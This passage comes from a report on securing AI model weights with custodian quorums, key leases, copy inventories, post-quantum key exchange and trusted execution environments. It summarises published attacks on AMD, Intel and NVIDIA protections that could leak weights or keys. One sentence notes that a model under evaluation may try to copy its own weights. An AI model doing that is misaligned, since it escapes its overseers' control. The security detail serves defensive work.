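Policy changes therefore need at least the same quorum as starting a copy. So does everything else that could produce the same result:

- the list of custodians and their public keys
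- the list of known-good measurements
- updates to the broker's own software
- backups of the broker's keys, and the procedure for recovering a lost administrator account

In NVIDIA's division of roles, the model provider defines the approved software and release conditions, while a key-release authority controls the reference values and the key system's configuration. Either party might be able to weaken the policy alone, so the quorum has to cover both.

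Zhou and colleagues describe how several people can control software updates. Each application has a contract, a small program on a blockchain, that lists the permitted software hashes, the authorized TEEs and the approvals an upgrade needs. *PASS* (2026), a paper on sharing access to blockchain wallets, describes this contract as setting the quorum rules. The developers submit the hash of a new version, and designated people such as developers, auditors and community representatives sign it. Once enough have signed, the contract adds the hash to its list. The brokers give the application's keys to machines running the new version only after a second contract, which covers the whole system, has updated its records.

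That second contract determines whether an application can get its keys. If somebody else controls it, they might be able to overrule the application's own approvers, so the approvers would need a say over both contracts. Zhou and colleagues, who work at Phala Network, also assume in their threat model that dstack's brokers and contracts work correctly.

A quorum inside one company offers weaker protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, calls for dual authorization of critical operations on the most sensitive models. That should stop one rogue employee, but it offers little protection if both employees obey a boss who orders them to approve, so the choice of custodians matters as much as their number.

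### What the custodians should approve

If custodians approve "the model" in general terms, the operator decides everything else. A precise approval is a record that each custodian signs, with a single-use number so that nobody can submit it twice. It should contain at least six items:

| Item | What could happen without it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | An approval for a harmless model could start a dangerous one, or a retrained version | The loading program hashes the file before decrypting it |
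| Measurement of the software | The operator could load the weights into a program that saves them to disk | The broker compares it with the attestation |
| Chip identities | The model could start on any genuine chip of the right type, including a thief's | The broker reads them from the chips' certificates |
| Site | The operator could move approved chips to another building or country | Inspectors visit, because attestation doesn't show where a chip is |
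| Number of instances | One approval could start thousands of copies | The broker counts releases |
| Expiry | The operator could use the approval years later, after researchers have found a flaw in the software | The broker checks a clock that the operator can't change |

When a group of machines has direct access to the weights, Thiergart and colleagues would keep the whole group in a single facility. Custodians would then have a specific place to name and inspect.

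To count instances, a broker has to tie each release to one launch. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes how Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the confidential computing company OPAQUE, does this. Each attestation binds the broker's challenge and the one-time key to one launch.

The count also needs protection, because an operator who can restore a backup of the broker from before the first release can reset the count to zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest counters that only go up. Software stores the current value with its encrypted data and rejects any backup whose value is lower than the last one it recorded.

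Brokers have to compare their records, because keeping separate counts could let an operator start more copies than were approved. Suppose an approval covers ten copies, three custodians hold shares, any two of them can start a copy, and each custodian's broker allows ten releases. The operator can collect 30 shares in total and, by rotating through the three possible pairs of custodians, start 15 copies.

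### Tying the key to the authorization software

After a model has started, its operator may want to raise a usage limit, retrain the model or give it access to new tools. The developer can include a program that allows these changes only with valid signatures from the custodians. But the developer could later remove this program, so the custodians would need a way to prevent that.

The developer puts the custodians' public keys and a program that checks for their consent into the image file from which the virtual machine starts. Auditors confirm that no command can reach the model without passing through this program. The custodians then put only this image's measurement, a hash of its contents, in the release policy. If an operator deletes the program or swaps in different public keys, the hash will change, and the brokers won't release the key that decrypts the weights.

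The public keys have to be in the part of the image that the hardware measures. If the program reads them from an ordinary settings file after it starts, the operator can replace that file without changing the measurement. The image also mustn't contain tools for changing it while it runs, such as an administrator's command line.

*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* includes a small check of this type. Each party signs a message with a credential for its role, and the service verifies the signature before enabling any operation. A client therefore can't use its connection to act as the model's owner and supply a key. Once a model is ready, the service also rejects attempts to replace it, and it limits the length of prompts and answers.

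If a policy accepted any software with the developer's signature, the developer could sign a version without the checker and start a copy without the other parties' consent. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips that hold the weights to run only code that someone has tested, authorized and signed. This helps against intruders, but for joint control, the custodians would have to approve each measurement themselves or put the signing key under the same quorum.

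### Leases and revocation

A broker that acts only when a model starts can't stop a copy that is already running. To make this possible, the broker can release the key with a time limit, called a lease, of 24 hours for example. Before the lease expires, the loading program has to attest again and request a renewal. If it doesn't get one, it erases the weights and the key from memory. Custodians can therefore stop a running copy within a day by refusing to renew its lease.

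The measured software has to enforce the lease, so auditors need to check the enforcement code carefully. The operator gains nothing by cutting the connection to the broker, since the program stops without a renewal. Setting back the clock is a better attack, because a virtual machine may take the time from its host. As a precaution, the program could count the tokens it produces, since the host can't slow that count, and stop after ten million without a renewal.

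Custodians might approve 90 days of operation, during which their brokers renew daily leases automatically unless a custodian objects. A shorter lease stops an unwanted copy sooner, but even a brief failure at the brokers then interrupts the service.

If each renewal needs t of n custodians, then n − t + 1 of them can stop the model by refusing. If three of five must consent, for example, three refusals stop it, and a lost share has the same effect as a refusal. Custodians could set a lower threshold for stopping than for starting. But if any one of the five could stop the model, a single hostile or careless custodian could shut down a service that many people rely on.

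According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE's standard lets a model's builder later withdraw access if the agreed conditions change. OPAQUE says it ran the key exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public test suite is weaker evidence because its 91 tests use synthetic attestations and skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. They show that the protocol's logic works, but not that a given machine is secure.

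Custodians also have to revoke old software. Suppose auditors find a flaw in the loading program and the developer issues a corrected version, but the policy still lists the old version's measurement. An attacker can start the old image, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

### Changing the keys

Custodians can replace their shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, they add a random line that passes through zero, such as 5x. The new line is 7 + 8x, and the new shares are (1, 4), (2, 1) and (3, 9). The key is still 7. If a thief stole the first custodian's old share, (1, 10), and later steals the third custodian's new one, (3, 9), the line through those two points gives 5 instead of 7. The Shamir version of dstack, by Zhou and colleagues, supports share rotation, and applications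 keep working because their own keys don't change. The custodians have to delete their old shares, and rotation doesn't protect the key if a thief already has two of them.

New shares don't help if someone has the root key itself. According to *PASS*, dstack derives an application's key as k = HMAC(root key, application identifier), where HMAC is a hash that needs a secret key. Anyone with the root key can therefore calculate every application's key. If someone obtains the root key, dstack generates a new one and accepts both for a handover period, so that applications can re-encrypt their data. It then destroys the old one.

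Replacing the key that wraps the data key takes little computation, since the broker only has to unwrap 32 bytes and wrap them again. Replacing the data key itself requires re-encrypting terabytes of model weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still advise against using one key for too many copies, because a single leak would expose them all. They also warn that weights are large enough to exceed the amount of data that a cipher can safely encrypt under one key.

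Alves and colleagues label every record with the period in which its key was in use, and the machines that hold the shares reject requests for retired keys. This works against an attacker who still has to request shares. Someone who already has the ciphertext and its data key can decrypt the weights on an offline computer and run them in ordinary inference software, without a broker or a lease.

A quorum can release the decryption key to a thief by mistake if the thief uses an extracted attestation key to forge an attestation. The custodians might check the record, agree that this copy should run, and send their shares of the decryption key to a machine that only appears to be a TEE.

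## Which copies would remain usable?

The key broker controls only the copies encrypted under its keys, and a developer has usually made many other copies of a model by the time it encrypts the finished version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and warn that insecure backups of the weights may defeat it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), which describes an SL5 facility with one-way network links and mathematically verified protocols, also covers only models that have finished training. Jain and colleagues leave defenses for training to future work.

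### Where the plaintext is

Usable weights can exist at eight points in a model's life:

| Stage | What needs the plaintext | Could a TEE cover it today? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Every GPU that holds part of the model | Plausible on one server, uncertain for a large cluster | Pattern Labs and Anthropic name the option but leave out its design |
| Checkpoints | The training software, when it restarts | As far as a TEE covers the training | Same as for training |
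| Fine-tuning | The training software | Probably, if the job fits on one server | Indirect: Asad and Grunseid ran inference on eight protected GPUs |
| Compression | A program that rounds the weights | Probably, because the program is short and rarely changes | Indirect, as for fine-tuning |
| Evaluation | Inference software, and sometimes retraining tools | Yes, for tests that only send prompts | Same as for customers' copies |
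| Interpretability research | The researchers' own tools | Only with strict limits on what the tools output | Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider TEEs relevant but leave the subject out |
| Backups | Nothing, until someone restores one | Ordinary encryption is enough until then | Routine practice |
| Copies at cloud partners and customers | Inference software | Yes, on supported hardware | Corvex sells this, and OPAQUE reports test runs on several makers' chips |

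Training is the hardest stage to protect. A large run spreads the model over thousands of GPUs in many servers that constantly exchange updates. Jain and colleagues point out that a single machine outside the protected boundary defeats the protection, so every server and every link between them has to support it. The tests described earlier covered eight GPUs in one server. Engineers also change training code far more often than they change a program that loads finished models, and each change produces a new measurement that somebody has to audit. If a run fails, engineers will want debugging tools, which a TEE disables.

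Jain and colleagues argue that training weights are less exposed than deployed ones because they change continuously and stay on a few closely managed clusters, whereas a deployed model sits unchanged for long periods on other companies' hardware. This is a good reason to protect inference first against outsiders, but a weaker one against insiders, because the developer's own staff work on the training clusters.

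Training software also saves checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights, so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. One checkpoint a day for three months leaves about 90 copies, or 180 terabytes for the two-terabyte model in the earlier example. The last few are nearly as capable as the released model. Early ones may be less capable, but they also lack the refusals that developers usually add near the end. A TEE could encrypt each checkpoint before it reaches the disk. The training software would then need the key after every crash, and custodians who insisted on approving each release of the key might have to do so at any hour.

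Fine-tuning sometimes produces only an adapter, a small file of changes that is useless without the original model, but full fine-tuning produces another complete copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an organization that adapts a model with its own data may count as the owner of the result, so some of the people who hold copies don't work for the original developer.

Most evaluations send prompts and read the answers, which an approved inference program can do inside a TEE. But the model under test may try to copy its own weights. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports on guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026 for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. The guidance is mainly for unreleased systems, including agents with reduced safeguards. The agencies want operators to focus especially on channels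 through which someone could copy the weights or run the model unmonitored.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, so they need more access than anyone else. A typical layer, as described earlier, computes y = Wx + b. Suppose a research tool lets its user choose x and read y exactly. An x of all zeros gives b. Setting only the first entry to 1 gives b plus the first column of W, and repeating this for each of the other entries reveals the remaining columns. If x has 10,000 entries, then 10,001 inputs reveal the whole layer, even though the weights never left the TEE as a file.

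Limiting the output would slow this down. If y also has 10,000 entries, W contains 100 million numbers, or 200 megabytes at two bytes each. At the 400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example, extracting them would take about three weeks, and a large model has hundreds of such layers. The same limit would make much legitimate research impractical, so a developer would probably have to let a few researchers work with fewer restrictions.

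### Training in a TEE or destroying the plaintext

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give two options for the earlier stages, both intended for models at SL4 or SL5 whose weights even the developer's own staff should not be able to read.

The first is to harden the servers that train and finish the model, encrypt the result, and destroy the plaintext immediately. They call this "best-effort". The plaintext exists for the whole of training, which may take months, and it is hard to destroy. Deleting a file often leaves its contents on the disk, and storage systems keep replicas and snapshots that the person deleting it may not know about. Encrypting the training disks from the first day and destroying their key at the end makes every replica on those disks unreadable at once, but doesn't affect a copy that an engineer moved elsewhere in the meantime.

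The other option is to train and finish the model inside a TEE and encrypt it there. This is technically harder, and encrypting the traffic between GPUs slows training, but it gives outside custodians much better evidence. They can check the attestations from the training run and audit the program to confirm that it wrote only encrypted files. With the first option, custodians have to trust the developer, because nobody can prove that the developer hasn't kept a copy.

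Confidential training also has to begin before the weights are worth stealing. For models that developers have already trained in plaintext, the only remaining options are hardening and destruction.

Destroying model weights immediately can conflict with investigating accidents. Under the October guidance, organizations should preserve the weights, and the environment in which they ran, as far as investigators need them. A developer whose agent misbehaved during training would have a reason to keep a copy that it had planned to destroy. To meet both needs, the developer can encrypt the investigators' copy under a key that the broker holds and delete the plaintext.

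### One plaintext copy is enough

A plaintext copy made at any time stays usable permanently, even if all the others are encrypted. Its holder doesn't need to contact the broker to use it, so the developer can't disable it by revoking access, letting a lease expire or changing a key. Because a thief has to succeed only once, the developer has to protect every copy for as long as it exists.

VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the March 2023 leak of the weights of Meta's original Llama model. Meta had been sharing them with approved researchers and had no way to get them back once the files were circulating. Meta released the next version's weights itself that July, so the case is better evidence that leaks are permanent than that they are harmful.

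The holder of a leaked copy can also fine-tune it on new data or compress it. The US telecommunications agency NTIA notes that people can do both with weights that developers have deliberately published.

Suppose a company has five copies of one model and encrypts only the production copy. One of its engineers can read the research storage and rent GPUs, but has no role in running the key broker. The engineer knows the architecture and has ordinary inference software.

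| Copy | Protection | Can the engineer run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Production copy | Encrypted, with a quorum for release | No |
| Checkpoint from before safety training | Storage permissions | Yes, and it has no trained refusals |
| Checkpoint from two weeks before release | Storage permissions | Yes, and it performs almost as well as the released model |
| Test copy compressed to four bits | Storage permissions | Yes, on seven H100s instead of 25 |
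| Partner's copy | The partner's own controls | No, but the partner's administrators can |

Even if the custodians refuse every request to start the production copy, the engineer can still run three versions of the model without asking them. The compressed copy is probably the most attractive because, at half a terabyte, it fits on a portable drive, and it needs the least hardware to run.

Suppose the engineer copies it on a Monday. On Tuesday, the company notices the gap, encrypts the other four copies, and destroys every plaintext file it can find. These steps will stop the next insider, but the copy on the engineer's drive will remain usable.

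### Listing and restricting the copies

The company in this example needed to know that it had five copies. *Picking AI's brain*, a summary of RAND's 2024 report by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists additional copies that nobody properly monitors among the ways around a company's main security system. RAND (2024) advised developers to move all copies to a few monitored systems with access controls, and to reduce the number of people authorized to use them. It said that few companies were taking these steps at the time, but that all the steps were feasible within a year.

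RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, sets out 262 controls for reaching the third security level. The controls are meant to protect against organized criminals and insiders using 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND expects organizations to phase in the controls within six to 12 months. Protecting a large training run with TEEs will probably take much longer, so for now SL3 is the more realistic protection for most of the copies in the example.

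RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security measures. One of those measures is to record where sensitive information is stored and who has access to it. For weights, a useful record would list each copy's location, hash, encryption key, authorized users and planned deletion date. It would have to cover checkpoints, compressed versions, backups and anything sent to a partner.

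An inventory can easily be too narrow. For example, a separate RAND list of controls calls for a centralized inventory of "production ML models". Taken literally, this would cover the production copy and perhaps the partner's, but none of the three copies that the engineer can run.

Access restrictions have to cover the same copies. RAND's original definition of SL3 allows no direct read access to weights, even for authorized staff. If the company had applied this rule to its research storage, the engineer could have used the checkpoints through a restricted interface but not copied the files.

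Leading developers may not have reached this level yet. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a December 2026 Financial Times report that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the claim. A sophisticated insider would look for the least protected copy. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against such insiders.

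### Harvest now, decrypt later

A stolen encrypted copy can also become usable later if the key leaks, as discussed earlier, or if someone breaks the encryption. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes a strategy called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they can't yet read and keep it until they can decrypt it. The US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), said in December that adversaries were already doing this.

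The cipher that encrypts the weights is the less likely part to fail. A large quantum computer could search for a 256-bit AES key in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, but that is still about 3 × 10^38 steps. AI systems have also started to find new attacks on ciphers. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that in July, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model improved an attack on a version of AES weakened by having fewer rounds of scrambling. The improvement did not affect AES as people use it.

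The exchange that delivers the data key is more vulnerable. The host's operator can copy the encrypted weights and record the message that carries the data key to the virtual machine. If the message was protected with an older public-key method, such as RSA or elliptic curves, a large quantum computer could calculate the virtual machine's private key from its public key, even if the virtual machine had erased the private key years before. The operator could then decrypt the recorded message to get the data key, and use that key to decrypt the weights.

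The threshold decryption described earlier has the same weakness, because a quantum computer could compute the secret exponent from a custodian's answer. Shamir's shares are themselves safe, but custodians who send them over a network have to protect the connection.

Post-quantum key exchange replaces the vulnerable step with one based on a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard for quantum computers too. The main US standard, ML-KEM, relies on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The virtual machine creates an ML-KEM key pair, and the broker uses the public key to send it a fresh secret that only the private key can recover. The two sides then use this secret to encrypt the data key. Corvex says it uses a version called Kyber-768 because weights may stay valuable for decades. Decades seems optimistic for a commercial product in such a fast-moving field,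 but five or ten years is long enough to justify the precaution.

ML-KEM came under some doubt in November 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum attack on the type of lattice problem it uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of independent cryptographers, examined the result in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that against ML-KEM at its current size, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far out of reach. But enlarging the keys would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed, and the group expects improvements to the attack in the near future.

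Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" in recent AI discoveries about cryptography, and that it was unclear whether the agencies were referring to Anthropic's discoveries.

The review group still recommends moving to post-quantum methods, because a quantum computer could break the older ones with far fewer resources. It advises using the highest security level an application can support, and encourages hybrids that combine different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break each of them. Kyber-768 is the middle of three standard sizes. A broker sends only a few kilobytes each time a model starts, so it could easily use the largest size. It could just as easily combine this with a slower method based on less structured lattices, on which Anthropic found no improved attack.

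A developer can't go back and strengthen a key exchange that somebody has already recorded. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange. A developer who followed the same timetable would give thieves four more years of exchanges to collect. By contrast, someone who learns to forge attestation signatures in 2035 can deceive brokers that still accept the affected chips, but can't use the forgery to decrypt an old recording. However, the NSA warns that signing methods built into hardware may be hard or impossible to update, so fixing this may require replacing the chips.

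Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise that encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage, but it is therefore still worth making them hard to steal. In the MeriTalk article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio urges agencies to limit opportunities to steal encrypted data. A developer can do this at little cost, and a thief who never obtained the ciphertext gains nothing if the key leaks.

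### Authorized instances and substitute models

Even if every copy is encrypted and no key leaks, people can misuse the copies that are supposed to run. Neither attestation nor the custodians' approval reveals why somebody is sending a prompt, so a TEE would run an attacker's requests like anyone else's. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* discusses a cyber espionage campaign that the company disrupted in November 2025. The attackers used Anthropic's model through official access, not a stolen copy, and built software around it that chained the stages of an attack together with little human involvement.

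An employee with permission to query the model could do the same on a smaller scale. The custodians could require the approved software to check accounts, limit usage and refuse some types of request, but a skilled user may disguise a harmful task as ordinary work. Encryption still forces these users to go through a service that somebody can monitor. Anthropic interrupted the espionage campaign, which it could not have done if the attackers had run a plaintext copy on their own servers.

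Someone can also get a model with similar abilities without copying the weights, either by downloading an open-weight model or by distillation, which means training another model on the protected model's answers. The NSA (2026) and two other US agencies accuse Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale.

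## Can the protected environment be broken through software?

Distillation yields only an imitation of a model. To extract the actual weights from a fully encrypted deployment, an attacker needs access to a server that is authorized to run them. An administrator with root access already has this, as does a remote thief who takes over the administrator's account. Without touching the hardware, either can start and stop virtual machines, read memory outside the protected environment, load older firmware and measure how long the server's operations take.

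The weights pass through the confidential virtual machine in plaintext before they reach the GPU, so an attacker who breaks the Intel or AMD processor's protection can steal them even if the GPU's protection holds. The virtual machine also holds the data key, and software attacks on TEEs usually leak small secrets such as this key much more easily than terabytes of weights.

### Isolation flaws in AMD and Intel processors

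Engineers call the server's own software the host and the virtual machine the guest. In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues (2024) found that a host could undo what an AMD guest had just written to memory. A processor first writes new values to its cache, a small, fast memory, and copies them to main memory later. The host could discard the cached values before they were copied, so the guest would continue with the old ones. For example, a login program might set a variable to zero, change it to one if the password is wrong, and let the user in if it finds a zero. If the host discards the one, any password works. The researchers logged in to a guest and gained administrator rights inside it. In another test, they recovered a private key.

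AMD's current version of the technology, SEV-SNP, relies on a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory. The processor checks this table before it lets the host write anywhere. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) showed that the host could write to the table while the processor was still setting it up, and that a single eight-byte write compromised the entire table. An attacker could then switch a guest into debug mode or forge its attestation. The forgery matters more for key custody, because a broker could release the data key to software the attacker had chosen.

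In January 2026, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, disclosed StackWarp, an attack on AMD chips whose cores run two programs at once. The host could change a setting on its half of a core to shift the other half's stack pointer, which holds the address of a program's temporary data. The results resembled CacheWarp's.

A joint review of TDX 1.5, published by Google and Intel in February 2026, found Intel's most serious recent flaw. It was in live migration, which moves a running guest to another server. A malicious host could change the guest's settings during the move so that it arrived in debug mode with its memory readable. The guest could already have passed attestation and received its key, and the broker would not have detected the change. A guest that loads a large model onto GPUs has little need for live migration, so the release policy can refuse any guest that permits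 it.

### A forged update to the processor

Microcode is a layer of instructions inside the processor that the manufacturer can update to fix bugs. AMD signs each update, and the processor checks the signature before loading it. Researchers at Google found that the check relied on an unsuitable hash function and a key AMD had copied from an example in a public NIST document, so they could write their own microcode that passed the check. This flaw, listed as CVE-2024-56161, is more fundamental than the others because it lets an attacker change the processor that is supposed to enforce the isolation.

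As a demonstration, Google published an update that made the processor's random number generator always return 4. A guest uses random numbers to create the one-time key pair that protects the data key on its way from the broker. The processor's generator is one of the guest's few sources of randomness that the host can't supply, so an attacker who fixed its output might be able to work out the guest's private key.

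| Flaw | Products affected | What the researchers obtained or showed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CacheWarp (CVE-2023-20592) | AMD EPYC, first to third generation | Administrator rights in a guest, a private key | Microcode for the third generation, none for the first two |
| Microcode signature flaw (CVE-2024-56161) | AMD EPYC, Zen 1 to Zen 4 | Their own microcode on the processor | New microcode and firmware |
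| RMPocalypse (CVE-2025-0033) | AMD EPYC, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Debug access, forged attestations | New firmware |
| StackWarp (CVE-2025-29943) | AMD EPYC with SEV-SNP, Zen 3 to Zen 5 | Administrator rights in a guest, a private key | New microcode |
| Live migration flaw (CVE-2025-30513) | Intel TDX 1.5 | Access to a guest's decrypted memory | New TDX module |

### Side channels that leak weights

A side channel is an unintended trace that a computation leaves, such as its timing or the order in which it uses memory. A computation can leave such traces even when the isolation works as designed. In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a side channel to copy neural networks from guests on AMD processors.

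AMD's memory encryption turns a value v at address a into the ciphertext

c = P(v ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where P is the cipher, T(a) is a mask calculated from the address, and ⊕ combines two strings of bits. Nothing in the formula changes over time, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. A host that can read the ciphertext can tell when a program writes the same value twice in a row, even though it can't tell what the value is. A neural network writes intermediate results to the same addresses again and again, and the pattern of repeats depends on its weights.

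These repeats don't contain enough information to reconstruct every weight. Yuan and colleagues instead trained a hyper-network, a neural network that outputs the weights for another network. From the record of repeats, it produces weights that do the same job as the victim's. The attacker only needs to know the type of input and the task, for example that the model diagnoses chest X-rays. One run of the victim is enough for a yes-or-no task. For a task with k categories, the attacker watches k runs and builds k yes-or-no models. Yuan and colleagues generated more than 8,000 sets of weights this way, and the copies reached 77% to 97% accuracy in tests.

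This probably wouldn't work on a large language model. It chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, so the attacker would need 100,000 yes-or-no models, which together still wouldn't write well. A confidential GPU also does most of the arithmetic in its own memory, where the host can't see even the ciphertext. AMD's fifth-generation EPYC processors have a setting that hides guests' ciphertext from the host, which removes the trace. Intel TDX uses the same type of encryption, but Yuan and colleagues expect that an attacker would need hardware access there, such as a tap on the memory bus.

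Other researchers have extracted nearly exact weights, but from tiny models. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack on Intel SGX, an older TEE that shields a single program. After each layer, a network applies a simple non-linear step called an activation function, and some implementations access different parts of memory for different inputs. By watching which parts were accessed, the attackers recovered all the first-layer weights of a network with 11 inputs, with an average error below 1%. *DNN Latency Sequencing* describes a related attack on SGX that reveals a model's architecture, such as the number and types of its layers, which would help a thief who had stolen only the weights.

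The data key is probably at more risk from side channels than the weights are. Yuan and colleagues note that earlier attacks using repeated ciphertext recovered complete private keys from encryption software, because that software writes values that depend directly on each bit of the key. A thief who obtained a guest's one-time private key this way could use it just as well as if a quantum computer had calculated it. Auditors should therefore examine the few thousand lines that handle keys even more closely than the inference code.

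### What an H100 reveals to its host

Software on the host can also watch the link between the guest and the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) examined six data paths across that link, and Gu and colleagues updated the results in the 2026 study described earlier.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | The driver's requests and the GPU's replies | Contents encrypted, but queue positions, message details and memory addresses exposed |
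| Memory transfers through that processor | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Contents encrypted, but timing hints at the size |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Contents encrypted, but a counter shows when a report arrives |
| Unified memory operations | Orders to move data and update address records | Working queues protected, but the queue that sets them up is partly exposed |
| Memory erasure | Orders to wipe memory, and completion signals | Orders readable but signed, completion signals unprotected |
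| CUDA | Weights, users' data and the programs that process them | Largely unknown, because the software is closed |

On the command path, an attacker can often infer a command's type from its unencrypted header. They can also alter the queue positions, which might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. On the second path, the team timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. The largest blocks took noticeably longer than the others, so timing reveals something about what the driver is doing.

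The signals confirming that memory has been erased look more worrying. The processor that wipes the memory can decrypt messages but not encrypt them, so it sends these signals unencrypted. If the host could fake one, the driver might reuse memory that still contained weights. Gu and colleagues call the unprotected signals a possible risk but did not carry out such an attack. The GPU also wipes its memory again before a reset exposes it.

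None of these tests extracted any model weights. The exposed details mostly show when the GPU is busy and with what type of work, much of which the server's operator already knows. But the researchers understand the path through CUDA less well than the others, and it matters most for theft.

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's security team and recommended encrypting the exposed queue details and either making transfers take a constant time or adding random delays. Neither version of the study mentions a reply from NVIDIA. Newer drivers use a separate key to sign erasure commands, but the researchers don't present this as a response to their report.

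### GPUBreach and graphics memory

An attacker may also be able to run a program on the GPU. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) describes GPUBreach, an attack made public in April 2026. It uses an effect called Rowhammer. When a program repeatedly reads the same memory cells, electrical interference can flip bits in neighbouring cells that the program has no permission to access.

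GPUBreach flips bits in the GPU's page tables, the records of where each program's data is stored. An attacker who falsifies these records can read and change everything in the GPU's memory. The researchers used this access to steal cryptographic keys from another program. They then used a flaw in NVIDIA's driver to take over the whole computer, even though a hardware unit limited which parts of main memory the GPU could reach. The whole attack took less than 20 seconds on an RTX A6000 workstation card.

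The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, which sits in separate chips around the GPU, while the H100 and B200 use HBM. On the website for GPUHammer, the team's earlier work, the researchers report bit flips on the A6000 but none on an A100, an older data-center GPU with HBM. They also saw none on an RTX 3080, which they list as a GDDR6 card, and suggest that the chip's maker or temperature may explain the difference. They couldn't test many chips because GPU memory is soldered in place. The lack of flips on an A100 is therefore weak evidence that an H100 is safe.

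NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the GPU can repair a single flipped bit. TechSpot reports that ECC reduces performance by about 10%. A newer attack, GPUThor, works even on cards with ECC, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*. It affects four of NVIDIA's workstation cards, all of which use GDDR6 memory.

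GPUBreach is also harder to use against a developer who serves a model from H100s, because the attacker has to run their own code on the GPU. In the deployment described earlier, one approved program has the GPU to itself and customers send only prompts. This barrier is gone if customers can upload their own GPU code or if someone has already broken into the inference program. The driver flaw could then be more serious than on a workstation, because NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, alongside the weights and the data key.

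Nobody in these studies broke a GPU in confidential mode. But if someone finds a way to flip bits in an H100's memory, little would limit the damage, because the weights are stored there in plaintext behind access controls. The memory type also matters more than the label "data center". NVIDIA's L40S is a data-center GPU, but it uses GDDR6. The RTX PRO 6000, which does support confidential computing, uses the newer GDDR7, which these tests didn't cover.

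### Mistakes in the deployment

A developer can lose the weights even if the chips have no flaws, for example through an error in the broker's code for checking attestations. The code might verify the signature but ignore the firmware version, or accept a certificate that the manufacturer has revoked. It might also check the processor and the GPU without confirming that they belong to the same machine. An attacker could then present a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere while the guest sends its weights to an unprotected one.

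Attestation seems hard to get right, even for specialists. *SoK* (Wang, Huang et al., 2026) reviewed 51 designs for TEEs on GPUs and other accelerators, and found that most lacked features needed for reliable attestation. The review includes the H100, but most of the designs are research projects, so the finding is stronger evidence about the difficulty of attestation than about NVIDIA's product.

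A simpler mistake is accepting a guest that is in debug mode. As with a GPU, the attestation shows whether debug mode is on, but the broker has to check. Engineers often allow debugging while they test a new system, and they have to remember to remove the exception afterward. A developer can catch both types of mistake by regularly sending the broker bad evidence, such as an attestation from a debug guest or a revoked certificate, and confirming that the broker refuses it.

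Retired software with a known flaw can still get keys as long as the policy lists its measurement, so developers should remove the old measurement as soon as the replacement works. They also have to check the policy after restoring the broker from a backup, because the backup may still list the old measurement.

Reproducible builds help if an attacker tampers with one build server, but not if everyone starts from the same compromised files. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. The attacker had become one of the project's maintainers and hidden part of the backdoor in the release archive, outside the public source repository. Anyone who rebuilt the program from that archive would have got the same backdoored program as everyone else. Auditors therefore need to trace each component to the source they have read.

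The approved inference program may also contain an accidental security flaw. In August 2025, the security company Wiz described three flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server. Together they let a remote attacker without an account run code on the server, and Wiz named model theft as one possible consequence. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in a new version. If the flawed version had been the approved program in a TEE, it would have passed attestation, and the attacker's code would have run in the same environment as the plaintext weights.

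RAND's limit on outgoing data would slow this theft, provided the thief can't disable the limit. A remote thief who breaks into the inference program can't change a limit enforced by separate network equipment, but a root administrator may be able to switch it off. Putting the limit in the measured program prevents the administrator from disabling it, but not someone who has taken over that program.

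### Patches, and the time before them

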